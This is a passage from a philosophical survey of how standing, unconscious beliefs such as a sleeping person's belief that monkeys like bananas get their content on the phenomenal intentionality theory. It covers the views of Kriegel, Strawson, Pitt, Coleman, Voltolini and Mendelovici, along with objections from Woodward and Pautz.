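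This removes the appearance of magic but weakens the connection with consciousness. A liquid is poisonous because of its actual chemistry. Likewise, if the sleeper's belief has its disposition because of actual facts about her, those facts ground the belief, and the interpreter's conscious thought enters only into the description of what the belief is disposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless counts the possible interpreter's states as the phenomenal states that ground her belief. This fits a definition of derivation that allows merely possible sources, but such grounding is much weaker than the kind by which a speaker's intention is supposed to give a word its meaning.

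It also fits badly with how Kriegel introduces the theory. He writes that intentionality enters the world when the right kind of phenomenal character appears, and that without phenomenal intentionality there would apparently be no intentionality. But if a merely possible interpreter is enough, some things could have derived content in a world where nothing had ever been conscious, because the interpreter could exist in another possible world. To avoid this, Kriegel could add to the definition a requirement that something in the same world be conscious, or that the state belong to a conscious subject.

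Another difficulty, which apparently no one has raised in print either, comes from Kriegel's claim that phenomenal content depends only on what is going on inside the subject. The sleeper's belief is about the monkeys on our planet, not lookalike animals on a distant one. An interpreter who would have the same experiences on either planet would need some way to pick out our monkeys. Kriegel suspects that conscious thoughts refer to things roughly by describing them. The interpreter might then think that the sleeper's belief is about the animals she has actually seen and read about. This could work, but the interpreter's thought would determine what her belief is about only with the help of facts about her surroundings.

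### Thermostats and tree rings

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets too cold, so one could interpret it as believing that the room is cold and wanting to warm it. Dennett is willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple system with beliefs and desires. Critics have long objected to this, but none seems to have raised the same objection in print against Kriegel's definition, which does not restrict the states that an interpreter may consider.

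One reply is that an ideal interpreter would not ascribe a belief to the thermostat, because the interpreter already knows how its parts work. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit, and ascribing a belief to it would add nothing to this explanation. But the interpreter also knows how every neuron in the sleeper's brain works, and could predict all her movements without ascribing beliefs to her. If physical knowledge makes the thermostat's belief superfluous, it seems to make hers superfluous too.

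The difference is presumably that she has conscious states and the thermostat does not. Suppose she thinks about her visit to the sanctuary and then consciously decides to buy bananas. The interpreter knows both contents from the start, and wants to understand why one thought led rationally to the other. The belief that monkeys like bananas explains this. The thermostat has no conscious thoughts to connect, so the interpreter has no such transition to explain. This is a good reason for treating the cases differently, but it makes her belief depend on her own conscious life in much the way inferentialists say it does.

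Kriegel could instead accept that the thermostat has derived content. He intends his account to cover words and pictures, which nobody takes to be thinking, and he allows that a tree's rings can represent its age to a botanist. A thermostat's state might represent the temperature in the same way. He would then need another explanation of why the sleeper has a mind and the thermostat does not. In earlier work with Horgan, he suggests that a state is mental to the extent that it is suitably related to prototypical mental states, all of which are phenomenally intentional. The sleeper's belief is closely related to her own conscious thoughts, while the thermostat has no conscious thoughts. So the interpreter could explain at most why her belief has content, and the belief's relation to her own conscious states would have to explain why it is a belief.

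## Strawson, Pitt and Coleman on content without consciousness

Searle, Bourget and Kriegel disagree about where the sleeper's belief gets its content, but all allow that a state without experience can have content because of experiences elsewhere. Galen Strawson, David Pitt and Sam Coleman are much less willing to allow this. If content consists in phenomenal character, a state with no phenomenal character of its own seems to have no content. Strawson and Pitt mostly conclude that the sleeper's belief is not about anything while she sleeps. Coleman concludes instead that people can have phenomenal qualities they are not conscious of.

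### Strawson on belief dispositions

Strawson, in *Real Intentionality v.2*, considers the belief that grass is green. When nobody is thinking about grass, this belief is a disposition, for instance to say yes when asked whether grass is green and intending to tell the truth. We may have to mention the proposition that grass is green to specify the disposition, but it does not follow that the disposition has that content. An object's disposition to cause experiences of red is not itself red, and a fragile vase does not already contain any breaking. Similarly, the sleeper is disposed to have thoughts about monkeys but is not thereby in a state with the content of those thoughts.

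These analogies show that a disposition need not share the features of what it produces, but not that content works this way. Content might instead be like being poisonous, or like being red on a response-dependent view of colour. Strawson sets the response-dependent view aside by specifying the "ordinary naïve" sense of "red", so he needs a separate reason to think that content resembles redness in that sense.

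Strawson's reason is that a thought's causes do not by themselves settle what it is about. When Lucy thinks about Mandy, a moose she has seen, the causes of her thought include Mandy, the light that Mandy reflected, and activity in Lucy's optic nerve. He argues that she is thinking about Mandy and not about the light because her experience includes her taking it to be an experience of that moose. Without this conscious taking, her thought would be about all of its causes or none of them. But the causes still matter, since if a freak brainstorm gave exactly the same experience to Louis, who has never come across a moose, he would not be thinking about Mandy.

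This is also a reply to anyone who attributes the content to the neural structure underlying the disposition. Strawson expects that nobody will hold this view, but followers of Fodor hold a very similar one, since they believe in stored mental sentences.

The argument is less effective against derivativists. While asleep, Lucy is disposed to have an experience that would include taking it to be of Mandy, and a derivativist can say that this disposition determines what her standing belief is about. Strawson allows that books and road signs are about things in a derived way, but he reserves the word "intentionality" for underived cases and calls this a terminological decision. One could therefore accept his conclusion and still say that the sleeper's belief is about monkeys in the way a book is, so it is unclear how much of the dispute is about words.

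Strawson was less strict in a 2010 passage that Pitt quotes. There he considers attributing determinate intentionality to unconscious mental occurrences on the grounds that a conscious taking was involved in the process that first produced the relevant dispositions. The sleeper's unconscious states could then be about monkeys because she once consciously took something to be a monkey.

### Pitt's argument against derived content

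Pitt rejects this historical proposal. If a conscious state could give an unconscious state some intrinsic property that was enough for content, then content could exist apart from consciousness. If it could not, then having been caused by a conscious state would not give the unconscious state any content. He thinks every compromise of this kind involves three inconsistent claims:

1. Phenomenal character constitutes intentionality.
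2. Only conscious states have phenomenal character.
3. Some unconscious states have intentionality.

He thinks calling the intentionality of unconscious states "derived" does not help. If derived intentionality is real intentionality, the first claim applies to it, and if it is not, the third claim is false.

Pitt applies this to Declan Smithies, who argued in 2012 that beliefs are unconscious dispositions to make conscious judgements and inherit the content of those judgements. Smithies connects belief with consciousness through rationality, arguing that a state plays a rational role only if it is conscious or its content is accessible as the content of a conscious state. Pitt replies that a belief's relation to a state with phenomenal character may help us say which belief someone has, but does not give the belief phenomenal character.

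Pitt applies the same reasoning to language. Most defenders of derived content use words as their model, but he denies that words have meaning. He thinks that only people's experience of language has meaning, which they merely associate with the marks on a page. His view is consistent, but anyone who thinks that the word "cat" means cats will take it as a reason to reject his first claim. Like Vitasovic's similar charge, his argument counts only against the strong thesis, whose defenders cannot keep the sleeper's belief by calling its content derived.

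The remaining options are to deny that there are unconscious thoughts or to allow phenomenal character that the subject is not aware of. Pitt develops both and thinks people might have several kinds of unconscious states, but says he would deny unconscious thought if he had to choose.

### Contentless encodings

Pitt suggests that unconscious brain states are like photographs stored on a computer's hard drive. The drive contains no actual pictures, only encodings from which the right program and screen can produce them. A different program could use the same encodings to produce music. Similarly, a sleeping person's brain would contain an encoding from which it could produce the conscious thought that monkeys like bananas, but the encoding itself would not be about monkeys.

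Pitt then has to explain how states without content could take part in reasoning. Suppose a logic student learns that a statement of the form "if p then q" counts as true whenever p is false. This is counterintuitive, so at first she has to remind herself of the rule each time. After some practice, she notices that p is false and the conclusion occurs to her without the reminder. According to Pitt, one brain state encodes the thought that p is false and another encodes the rule, and together they cause a third state, which encodes the conclusion and produces the conscious thought. These states have their effects only through their physical properties, but they are connected in this way because of what the student consciously thought while practising.

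Pitt adapts this idea from Fred Dretske, who calls such a factor a *structuring cause*. The idea lets content help explain action, which was difficult for Searle and Kriegel. An encoding causes the sleeper to buy bananas the next day, and it has this effect because she once consciously thought about what monkeys like.

The explanation works only where conscious thought has shaped the unconscious process. Since natural selection cannot separate properties that always occur together, such as being triangular and being three-sided, Pitt attributes the encoding of very specific contents to consciousness. He says he has no account of how a conscious thought changes the brain. Some unconscious attitudes may also not have been shaped by conscious thought. For example, a man who unconsciously resents his brother may never have consciously thought anything resentful about him.

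### Whether beliefs are ever conscious

Coleman's *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* examines a dispute between Pitt and Tim Crane. Crane argues that beliefs are never conscious, because the stream of consciousness is made up of events, which unfold over time, whereas a belief is a state that persists, even through sleep. On Crane's view, when the zookeeper consciously thinks that monkeys like bananas, he is making a judgement, which is distinct from his belief.

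Crane also accepts that the content of thought depends on phenomenal character. Pitt objected that if beliefs have content and are never conscious, their phenomenal character must be unconscious, and neither he nor Crane accepted unconscious phenomenal character at the time. Pitt concluded that beliefs are essentially conscious, so the sleeper does not believe anything about monkeys while she sleeps, although her brain may be able to produce such a belief when she wakes.

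Coleman thinks beliefs can be conscious or unconscious. He argues against Crane that states can be conscious. A pain that lasts an hour seems to be wholly present at every moment of that hour. A long-lasting belief might also become conscious through an event, such as the start of a further thought about it. He argues against Pitt that people have occurrent unconscious beliefs. Someone crossing a busy street while absorbed in conversation seems to use beliefs about the traffic. If such beliefs have content, and content requires phenomenal qualities, then these qualities can exist unconsciously. Coleman accepts this consequence, which Pitt used as an objection to Crane.

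The implication for the sleeper is less clear. Coleman distinguishes unconscious beliefs from mere dispositions to form beliefs, and thinks the number of unconscious beliefs a person has is an empirical question. The sleeper's belief about monkeys has no obvious effect during the night, so it might be only a disposition.

### Coleman's three premises

Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, gives a more general argument:

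1. Mentality is essentially intentional.
2. Intentionality essentially rests on phenomenal qualities.
3. Some mentality is unconscious.

Coleman concludes that the essence of mentality is qualities that carry content, and that these can exist consciously or unconsciously. The first premise comes from Franz Brentano, the second from the phenomenal intentionality theory and the third from Freud. Coleman admits that Brentano, Freud and most defenders of the theory would not welcome the conclusion. Brentano thought all mental states are conscious, most defenders of the theory reject unconscious qualities, and Freud did not think unconscious processes resemble conscious experiences.

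Suppose again that a man unconsciously resents his brother. The third premise allows his resentment to be mental, the first implies that it is about something, and the second implies that its content rests on phenomenal qualities. But the second premise does not require these qualities to belong to the resentment itself. A derivativist will say that they belong to conscious states related to it. Coleman's argument works only if each state's content must rest on that state's own qualities.

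In a separate argument for this, Coleman says that treating an unconscious state as contentful because it could produce a contentful conscious state is like saying that an unlit bomb is already exploding. He adds that nobody has given another example in which being disposed to have some feature counts as having it. Like González-Castán's comparison with seeds and trees, this is a problem for Searle, but Bourget can reply that derived content is a different kind of content. Coleman then asks why a disposition to produce content should count as content at all. A defender of derived content might point to written words.

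Coleman also argues that his view explains how conscious and unconscious processes work together. The man's resentment might combine with a conscious thought about his brother's new car to produce a sarcastic remark. Coleman thinks that if the resentment had no genuine content, its interaction with the thought would be as puzzling as mind-body interaction was for Descartes. Pitt's encodings offer an alternative explanation, at least for processes that conscious thought has trained. For other cases, Coleman's explanation is simpler if there can be unconscious qualities.

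### Whether an unfelt quality is coherent

If "phenomenal character" means the way a state feels, unfelt phenomenal character is impossible by definition. Coleman therefore speaks of "mental qualities", and asks whether the qualities people know from conscious experience could also exist when nobody is aware of them. He uses Leopold Stubenberg's image of a cinema reel, whose frames are coloured whether or not the projector is lit. He also draws an analogy with water, which people usually recognise as a clear, drinkable liquid, though murky, undrinkable water is still water because it is H2O. Similarly, people identify mental qualities through awareness of them, but awareness may not be essential to them.

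Pitt argues that being conscious and having phenomenal character are different properties. A pain and an experience of bright yellow can both be conscious in the same sense, although their characters differ greatly. He considers a proposal on which an experience has its phenomenal character whether or not it is conscious. But he holds that the subject of an experience is aware of any aspect of it that is conscious.

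The distinction between the properties does not show that one can occur without the other. Pitt himself notes that they could be different even if they necessarily occurred together. Several philosophers argue that they cannot come apart, and Coleman answers them in turn:

- Strawson compares an experiential quality without experience to the bending of a branch without a branch. Coleman replies that this assumes that only consciousness can have such qualities, which is the point in dispute.
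- Charles Siewert argues that the difference between something's looking yellow and something's looking blue cannot exist in a person to whom nothing looks any way at all. Coleman replies that something's looking yellow may consist of a quality and awareness of it, and that the quality could remain without the awareness.
- Searle claims that unconscious qualities would imply dualism, because the unconscious brain contains only neurophysiological processes. Coleman points out that Searle treats conscious experience as a neurophysiological process and does not explain why an unconscious quality could not be one.

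These replies are reasonable, and none of the objections shows that unfelt qualities are contradictory. But it is still hard to understand what an unfelt pain would be like. The cinema reel analogy does not help much, because anyone can take the film out of the projector and see its colours, but nobody can inspect a pain except by feeling it.

Coleman allows a mental quality to be identified either as an intrinsic quality that people know through introspection or by its distinctive functional role. If functional role is enough, the idea of unfelt qualities is clearly coherent, since an unconscious state could do much of what an experience of yellow does. But then functional role would apparently determine the content of unconscious states, which many defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory deny it can do. The intrinsic reading avoids this problem but makes it much harder to say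 when an unfelt quality is present.

Voltolini (2023), in *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental*, criticises both options. He doubts that sensations and conscious thoughts share any intrinsic quality that underlies their being experienced. He also points out that many non-mental states have functional roles, and thinks that trying to specify which roles are mental might become circular. Coleman can answer the first point by saying that all mental qualities determine what a state is like when someone is aware of it, so pains and thoughts need not share a further quality.

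### What could show that there are unfelt qualities

Blindsight is the most familiar candidate for content without consciousness. Lawrence Weiskrantz studied people with damage to V1, part of the visual cortex, who had no conscious vision in part of their visual field. When he asked them to guess whether a light had flashed there, they did much better than chance. They may have had visual experiences they were unaware of, or information may have reached other parts of their brains without producing any experience.

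Pitt tries to strengthen the first explanation by considering what phenomenal character does in ordinary vision. It seems to enable people to tell red things from black ones by looking. People who see only in black, white and grey often cannot do this. Some people with blindsight, however, seem to be able to discriminate colours in the blind part of their visual field. If this ability normally depends on phenomenal character, perhaps it does in blindsight too. Pitt concedes that the argument is inconclusive, because information without experience could also explain these results. Total colour blindness also gives the argument less support than it seems to, because in the usual inherited form the eye's cone cells do not work properly, so people with the condition lack much of the information about colour as well as the experience.

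Pitt also has an argument about colour chips. Suppose someone cannot tell chip A from chip B, or B from C, but can tell A from C. Then A and B must differ in colour, because otherwise A would be as hard to tell from C as B is. If three colour experiences, perhaps afterimages, are related in the same way, then experiences A and B must differ in phenomenal character even though the person is not conscious of any difference.

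One might object that an experience has exactly the colour it appears to have. Pitt replies that B would then have two colours at once, because it appears to match both A and C, which have different colours. But he also considers Howard Robinson's idea that B looks different beside A than beside C. This suggests a simpler explanation. The person may have one experience while comparing B with A and another while comparing B with C, and each may be exactly as it appears. Pitt assumes that a single experience keeps the same colour through both comparisons, but nothing in the example requires this. He also accepts that only psychologists can find out whether such series of experiences ever occur.

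Pitt also suggests that ordinary brains may produce thoughts that are conscious in themselves but not for the person. This suggestion does not need unfelt qualities. In his example, surgeons replace half of a man's brain with half of Penelope's. Her half continues to produce conscious thoughts, which sometimes cause his actions although he is not aware of them. People whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically separated seem to have two centres of consciousness, and we attribute both to the same person. Pitt thinks we could likewise attribute Penelope's thoughts to the man.

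This is coherent, but influencing someone's actions is not enough to make a thought his, since a blackmailer's thoughts also influence his victim's actions. Pitt can add that Penelope's thoughts arise in the man's head. But the suggestion would do little to explain the sleeper's belief about monkeys unless a hidden conscious thought about them continued all night, presumably along with one for each of her other beliefs.

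Behaviour alone probably cannot show whether an experience's qualities can occur without consciousness, since information without experience could always have produced the same behaviour. Neuroscientists would have better evidence if they could identify one brain process that makes an experience yellowish and another that makes it conscious, and then look for the first without the second. Pitt mentions a proposal that different visual pathways support consciousness and qualitative experience, but knows of no consensus about it. Coleman agrees that his side must give an account of awareness, and allows that the existing ones may all fail.

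### Voltolini on intentional states that are not mental

Voltolini thinks that a state is mental if and only if it is an experience, so he denies that the sleeper's belief is mental. But unlike Strawson and Pitt, he thinks that such a belief has content in the same way as a conscious thought does. He therefore rejects all three of Coleman's premises. He thinks that a stomach ache is mental but not about anything, that some intentional states have nothing to do with phenomenal character, and that no unconscious state is mental.

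As evidence for such intentional states, Voltolini cites a case that John Marshall and Peter Halligan reported in 1988. It involved hemineglect, a condition in which people with brain damage fail to notice things on one side, usually the left. The patient looked at two pictures of a house, one with flames on the left side, and reported no difference between them. But when the researchers asked which house would be better to live in, the patient tended to choose the one that was not burning. Voltolini concludes that a perception the patient was not aware of influenced the choice.

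Voltolini argues that such a state can explain what someone does without being mental. Suppose a frightening sight upsets a man's digestion, which causes a terrifying hallucination, and he runs away. His digestion helps to explain why he runs, but nobody thinks that digestion is mental. Voltolini also describes someone who closes a mathematics book in frustration, partly because the theorem is so complicated and partly because she unconsciously desires to be the best mathematician in the world. The content of the theorem is not a mental state, yet it helps to make her action reasonable. He thinks the unconscious desire can also help to make it reasonable without being mental.

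Neither example quite supports this conclusion. The man's digestion is not about anything, so it does not show how a non-mental state could explain an action through its content. The theorem has content, but it gives the mathematician a reason only because she consciously understands it, and she is not conscious of her desire. The burning house case is better evidence, since it suggests that a state can influence a choice because of what it represents even when the person is unaware of it.

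A defender of the phenomenal intentionality theory could agree with Voltolini that the sleeper's belief is not mental, but not that its content is independent of experience. She would still have to explain how the belief gets its content from experience or, like Mendelovici, deny that it has content.

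## Mendelovici's account of beliefs as self-ascribed

Angela Mendelovici starts from much the same place as Strawson and Pitt but reaches a less drastic conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her with Pitt and Katalin Farkas among the few defenders of the strong thesis, so she holds that the sleeper is not in any intentional state. But she also holds that the sleeper believes that monkeys like bananas, and that the sleeper herself gives this belief its content. She set out the view in her 2018 book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* and has developed it in several papers since.

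### Defining intentionality by examples

In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici defines intentionality by pointing to conscious thoughts and perceptions, as she does in her work with Bourget. Intentionality is whatever feature people notice in these states when they are tempted to call them "about" something. Other states are intentional if they have the same feature, even if nobody can notice it in them.

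In the book, she argues that this feature is phenomenal character. The sleeper's belief has no phenomenal character, so it could be intentional only if it derived its intentionality from the sleeper's conscious thoughts. Mendelovici doubts that one state can derive intentionality from another.

The belief instead has *derived representation*, which depends at least partly on phenomenal intentionality but may be a different kind of thing. In *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions*, Mendelovici gives two reasons to think it is different. First, derived representation is always relative to someone. A stop sign means "stop" to people but not to cats, and it means nothing in itself. Second, derived contents can be indeterminate, whereas she thinks the contents people are immediately aware of cannot be.

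Stratman (2021), reviewing *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, worries that defining intentionality by conscious examples is biased against standing beliefs, or else makes the dispute about them merely verbal. The first charge seems too strong, because the definition allows an unconscious state to be intentional if it has the right feature. Only the further claim that this feature is phenomenal character excludes the sleeper's belief. The second charge is more convincing. Woodward (2019), in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, also thinks that the strong thesis, as Mendelovici develops it, differs only in notation from views that grant standing beliefs a derived intentionality. In her later paper, Mendelovici calls it an open question whether derived representation is a kind of intentionality. Woodward thinks the real disagreement is about how a standing belief gets its content.

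Stratman raises another objection, using his belief that he has to pick up his daughter from school at three, a thought that crosses his mind only now and then during the day. He says that on Mendelovici's view, this belief is intentional while he is thinking it and only derivatively representational the rest of the time, and that it is mysterious how intentionality could switch on and off. Mendelovici has a simple answer, because her later paper counts the standing belief and the conscious one as distinct states, though she says that nothing depends on this. His standing belief can then last all day without changing, while conscious thoughts with the same content come and go.

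### Stop signs, foxes and a salt shaker

According to Mendelovici, an item belonging to a subject derivatively represents a content for that subject if and only if the subject ascribes the content to it, and the ascription gives the item that content. The item can be a conscious content, an internal state or the subject herself. To ascribe a content to something is to take that thing to have or stand for the content.

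She supports the formula with examples other than mental states. A stop sign means "stop" because people assign it that meaning. The word "fox" stands for foxes because English speakers accept, perhaps only implicitly, that it does. If someone describing a robbery over dinner says "Let the salt shaker stand for the getaway car", the salt shaker then stands for the car, whether or not it looks like a car or has any causal connection with one.

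Mendelovici argues from such cases that ascribing a content to something is enough to make it derivatively represent that content. She then argues that people sometimes ascribe contents to their own conscious contents, to their internal states or to themselves. If so, some mental items have derived contents.

This argument shows at most that ascription is sufficient, but the formula also makes it necessary. Woodward points out that the book officially states only a sufficient condition for standing beliefs. That would allow something else to give the sleeper's belief its content and also dispose her to ascribe that content to herself. The later paper's formula rules this out, but the examples give less support to the claim that ascription is necessary. Everyone agrees that signs and words depend on the people who use them, but a follower of Fodor will deny that beliefs are like signs in this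 respect. Here Mendelovici has to rely on her general arguments that causal links with the world cannot produce content.

The examples are more effective against Kriegel, who already accepts that unconscious content comes from interpretation. Mendelovici stipulates that her pen stands for the person with the longest hair on Earth. The pen then stands for that person for her and for anyone who accepts the stipulation, but not for other people or for butterflies. Similarly, if an ideal interpreter ascribed a belief about monkeys to the sleeper, the sleeper would have that content only for the interpreter, as Kriegel's remarks about the visual system suggest. On Mendelovici's account, the belief is about monkeys for the sleeper only if the sleeper is the interpreter.

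### Cashing-out thoughts

The mental *supervenes* on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. A philosopher can think that the mental supervenes on the physical without bringing this definition to mind. She may be aware only of the word "supervenes", an image of one thing above another, and a vague sense that one thing depends on the other. Mendelovici calls what the philosopher is aware of the *immediate content* of her thought. This content includes much less than what we normally take her to be thinking.

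If someone asked the philosopher what she meant, she might think, "By 'X supervenes on Y', I mean that there can be no difference in X without a difference in Y." This is a *cashing-out thought*, a thought that one content unpacks into another. By having it, she ascribes the fuller content to the poorer one. Mendelovici thinks that being disposed to have this thought after sufficient reflection is also enough for her to ascribe it. Her vague conscious content therefore already stands for the full definition, even if she never spells it out.

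Mendelovici (2019), in *Immediate and Reflective Senses*, describes a philosopher who introduces the name "Ent" for a long claim about what physicalism entails. The name is useful because the philosopher can reason with it without having the whole claim in mind. Mendelovici denies that the fuller content is contained in the shorter one. She gives the example of Gabriel, who can still think that the mental supervenes on the physical but suddenly finds that he cannot explain what he means by it. This would be odd if the definition were part of his thought.

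Someone who thinks about a bachelor might go on to think of an unmarried man, but also of a man who lives alone, or of the word "bachelorette". Not all thoughts that tend to follow another spell out its meaning, which is a problem for theories that derive a thought's content from its usual effects, because they have to say which effects count. Cashing-out thoughts offer a solution because they specify what the thinker meant by the first thought. This solution requires people to be disposed to have thoughts of this special kind.

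Mendelovici distinguishes two ways of ascribing a content. One is *direct* ascription, which includes the ascribed content itself, as when someone thinks that by "bachelor" he means *unmarried man*. Direct ascription gives him a kind of mental shorthand, but it does not let him represent anything he could not in principle represent consciously.

An *indirect* ascription refers to a content without including it. In Mendelovici's example, she thinks that by "Eleni" she means her first child. She thereby ascribes the child herself to her concept, although the child is not part of anything she is immediately aware of. Someone can also use "arthritis" to mean whatever medical experts mean by it. Bourget's blind man, Bob, could similarly think about colours by deferring to people who see them.

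Indirect ascription also explains how a belief's content can depend on the believer's surroundings. Suppose that by "monkeys" the sleeper means the kind of animal she has seen in zoos. A duplicate of her on a planet with lookalike animals would have the same cashing-out thought, but would ascribe to herself a content about a different species. This explanation works only if conscious contents can refer to things in the world, and Mendelovici admits that it is not trivial to explain how they do. In the book, she proposes that a content refers to whatever matches it. Woodward doubts that matching alone can pick out particular objects, and expects Mendelovici to also need causal chains and something like the words "this" and "here".

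### Ascribing a belief to oneself

In the cases so far, the thinker ascribes a further content to something already in her consciousness. A person in dreamless sleep has nothing in her consciousness, so Mendelovici proposes that a standing belief is a content people ascribe to themselves as a whole. She compares this with the theme or moral of a book. Readers may take a novel as a whole to be about the futility of revenge even though none of its sentences mentions futility and no part of it stands for that theme.

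People ascribe contents to themselves in this way by being disposed to accept them as their own. Someone who would accept, on considering the matter, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris already counts as believing it. The belief's content also includes whatever its parts cash out into. If a woman is disposed to accept that she believes George is a bachelor, and by "bachelor" she means an unmarried man, then she has a standing belief that George is an unmarried man.

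The sleeper is disposed to accept the content that monkeys like bananas as her own if someone wakes her and brings up the subject. She is also disposed to explain what she means by "monkeys", perhaps as long-tailed climbing animals of the kind she saw at the sanctuary. She therefore believes that animals of that kind like bananas. Mendelovici allows that there may also be an internal state, such as a sentence about monkeys stored in her brain, but denies that having one is necessary or sufficient for having the belief.

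This is close to Bourget's view of standing beliefs. Mendelovici considers treating standing attitudes simply as dispositions to have the corresponding conscious ones, but prefers to add that people must accept them as their own. She imagines being disposed to have intrusive desires to drive off the road. If she does not accept these desires as her own, they are not among her standing desires, however often they occur to her. Bourget can exclude idle daydreams from a person's beliefs by requiring conviction, but an intrusive desire may feel as strong as any other. The added requirement seems to exclude such desires where a test of strength might not.

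### Indeterminate contents

What people say they mean can depend on when someone asks them. A man who thinks that John is a bachelor might say on one occasion that a bachelor is an unmarried man, and on another that a bachelor is a man available for marriage. The pope is a bachelor on the first explanation but not on the second. Mendelovici does not specify how much reflection is enough or in what circumstances it must happen, so nothing determines which explanation counts. She concludes that the content of the man's thought may be indeterminate between the two.

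The same can be true of the sleeper. She might count chimpanzees as monkeys while chatting at the zoo but remember on a quiz night that they are apes. There may then be no fact about whether her belief that monkeys like bananas applies to chimpanzees.

Mendelovici calls this indeterminacy "a feature, not a bug". In a later paper, she argues that people have strong evidence of determinacy only for the contents they are immediately aware of, which are phenomenal contents. Derived contents merely capture what people take themselves to think beyond their phenomenal contents, and she does not use them to explain anything that would require them to be determinate.

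Vitasovic objected to even rare indeterminacy in Kriegel's derived contents because the theory is supposed to provide determinate content. Mendelovici claims determinacy only for phenomenal contents. But she thinks derived contents matter for judging whether people are rational, so there will sometimes be no fact about whether a person's beliefs are consistent. This seems acceptable. A man who says that the pope is and is not a bachelor may be contradicting himself or using "bachelor" in two senses, and it isn't always clear that there is a fact about which he is doing.

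### Believing as part of the content

Even if the sleeper ascribes the right content to herself, something has to make her state a belief that monkeys like bananas rather than a hope that they do. According to Mendelovici, the attitude of believing or hoping is itself a represented content. A belief that monkeys like bananas might represent that it is the case that they do, and a desire might represent that it would be good if they did. The sleeper can therefore ascribe the attitude to herself along with the rest of the content. Reflection can leave the attitude indeterminate too, for instance between believing that something will happen and fearing that it will.

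Mendelovici takes an argument for this view from Steven Pearce. Sue wants a job and believes that if she bribes the recruiter she will get it, so she bribes the recruiter. If she had merely believed she would get the job, without wanting it, her action would not make sense. According to Pearce, we want to explain the effects of her desire by the fact that it is a desire, and we cannot do this if being a desire just consists in having those effects. But if her desire represents getting the job as good, she can conclude that the bribe is good too.

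One problem is that a person can entertain the idea that something is true without believing it. If representing a content were only entertaining it, adding "this is the case" would not turn it into a belief. Mendelovici therefore suggests that people accept whatever they represent unless they also represent something that cancels the acceptance, such as that it may not be true.

### Self-verifying fictions

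Mendelovici calls beliefs *self-verifying fictions*. They are fictions because people make them up, and self-verifying because making them up brings them into existence. When the sleeper wakes and says that of course she believes monkeys like bananas, she manifests the disposition that made it true that she believed it. Without that disposition, she would not have had the belief.

The word "fiction" is a little misleading, since the sleeper cannot decide what she would accept on reflection the way a novelist decides what happens in a story. But it captures the claim that there is no further fact about her beliefs that her reflective verdict has to match. For this reason, Mendelovici agrees with the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker that beliefs do not need scientific validation. Neuroscientists could not discover that nobody has beliefs, because taking oneself to have them is enough.

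Woodward objects that this makes people infallible about their beliefs. If the sleeper's reflective verdict about what she believes makes itself true, she can't be wrong once she has reflected enough. Woodward thinks psychological facts could prove her wrong. He cites experiments in which people heard a sentence with a missing sound, such as "It was found that the *eel was on the axle". They reported hearing "wheel", but when the last word was "orange" they reported hearing "peel". He thinks something very much like unconscious inference fills in the missing sound. Similarly, a person who gets a joke laughs at once, without first calling to mind the facts that make it funny. Woodward concludes that beliefs affect people through their contents before people ascribe those contents to themselves, so they could ascribe the wrong ones.

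Mendelovici can say that the states that fill in the missing sound are not beliefs and do not represent anything in her sense. She says the same about most of the states that cognitive scientists posit. This reply is consistent, but what people would say about oranges and peel fits what they hear so well that it is tempting to explain both by the same belief.

Woodward's other example is more difficult for Mendelovici. He sees his friend Susanna and smiles and waves because he has recognised her. He thinks that a "mental file" about Susanna makes his recognition about her, so he would be mistaken if he said that he had recognised Krista. Mendelovici can reply that he would not have reflected enough. But if reflection counts as sufficient only when it gives the right answer, something other than his verdict determines which answer is right. If sufficient reflection can still lead him to say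 "Krista", then Mendelovici's account implies that he recognised Susanna as Krista, which is hard to believe.

Woodward suggests instead that conscious thought programs the brain by producing neural structures that encode conscious contents and imitate the inferences people would consciously draw from them. This resembles Pitt's view of encodings, except that Woodward allows the structures to have derived content. He reports that Mendelovici told him in correspondence that she does not see his account as a competitor to hers. There could be two kinds of derived representation, one consisting in what people ascribe to themselves and the other in what their brains encode. Woodward accepts this, but adds that some kinds of derived representation have greater psychological reality than others. His kind seems more useful for explaining why the sleeper buys bananas, while Mendelovici's seems better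 suited to describing what the sleeper would stand by.

### Lina on her island

In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, his review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Pautz imagines Lina, a character in Mendelovici's book, as a child who has always lived alone on an island and has no language. Lina has beliefs and desires about the objects and kinds of thing around her, and these go beyond what she experiences through her senses. But she need not be disposed to think that one content cashes out into another. Pautz thinks Mendelovici's account is too sophisticated for her. He thinks her experiences and rich dispositions to act are enough to give her these beliefs, as his own account implies.

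According to Pautz, Mendelovici briefly replies in her book that animals and children might have cashing-out thoughts because such thoughts are undemanding. He wonders whether there is any evidence that they do.

How demanding the account is depends on what accepting a content as one's own requires. Mendelovici mentions being disposed to think that one represents a certain content. Lina probably has no concept of representing, so she would not qualify. The later paper refers to accepting a content as one's own upon entertaining it. If this means only that Lina would go along with the thought that there is fruit behind the rocks when it occurred to her, she could easily qualify. But her belief would then be little more than a disposition to think something with conviction, which is already Bourget's view. Mendelovici could also deny that Lina has standing beliefs, while allowing that she has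 contentful experiences and behaves just as believers do. This is hard to accept if we think that small children and dogs plainly believe things about where their food is.

Pautz also supposes that Lina later invents a language and writes "68 plus 57 equals 125" in a notebook. Her conscious thought may be only a vague one about number-like things, which she is disposed to cash out into the full mathematical content. In Mendelovici's view, the phenomenal character of the cashing-out thought determines that content. Pautz objects that a brain in a void might then exist for twenty seconds with this mathematical experience as its whole mental life. He does not see how it could have the concept of number without a language or the ability to experience several things at once. Mendelovici could say, as Horgan and Tienson do, that such an experience requires a background of others, but she would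 then have to explain why an experience of a single colour does not.

### Whether ascription is too easy

Other people may think that the account makes representation too easy, since it seems that a person only has to ascribe a content to herself to represent it. Mendelovici accepts this and says that it should be this easy, because derived representation requires nothing more than self-ascription. She adds that the account is also demanding in the right way, since a person can ascribe a content only if she can specify it or at least pick it out.

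The ease of self-ascribing beliefs is less worrying than it sounds, because a person must still be disposed to accept the content, though nothing more is needed. A man cannot come to believe that he can fly just by announcing that he believes it, since he would not accept the claim on reflection.

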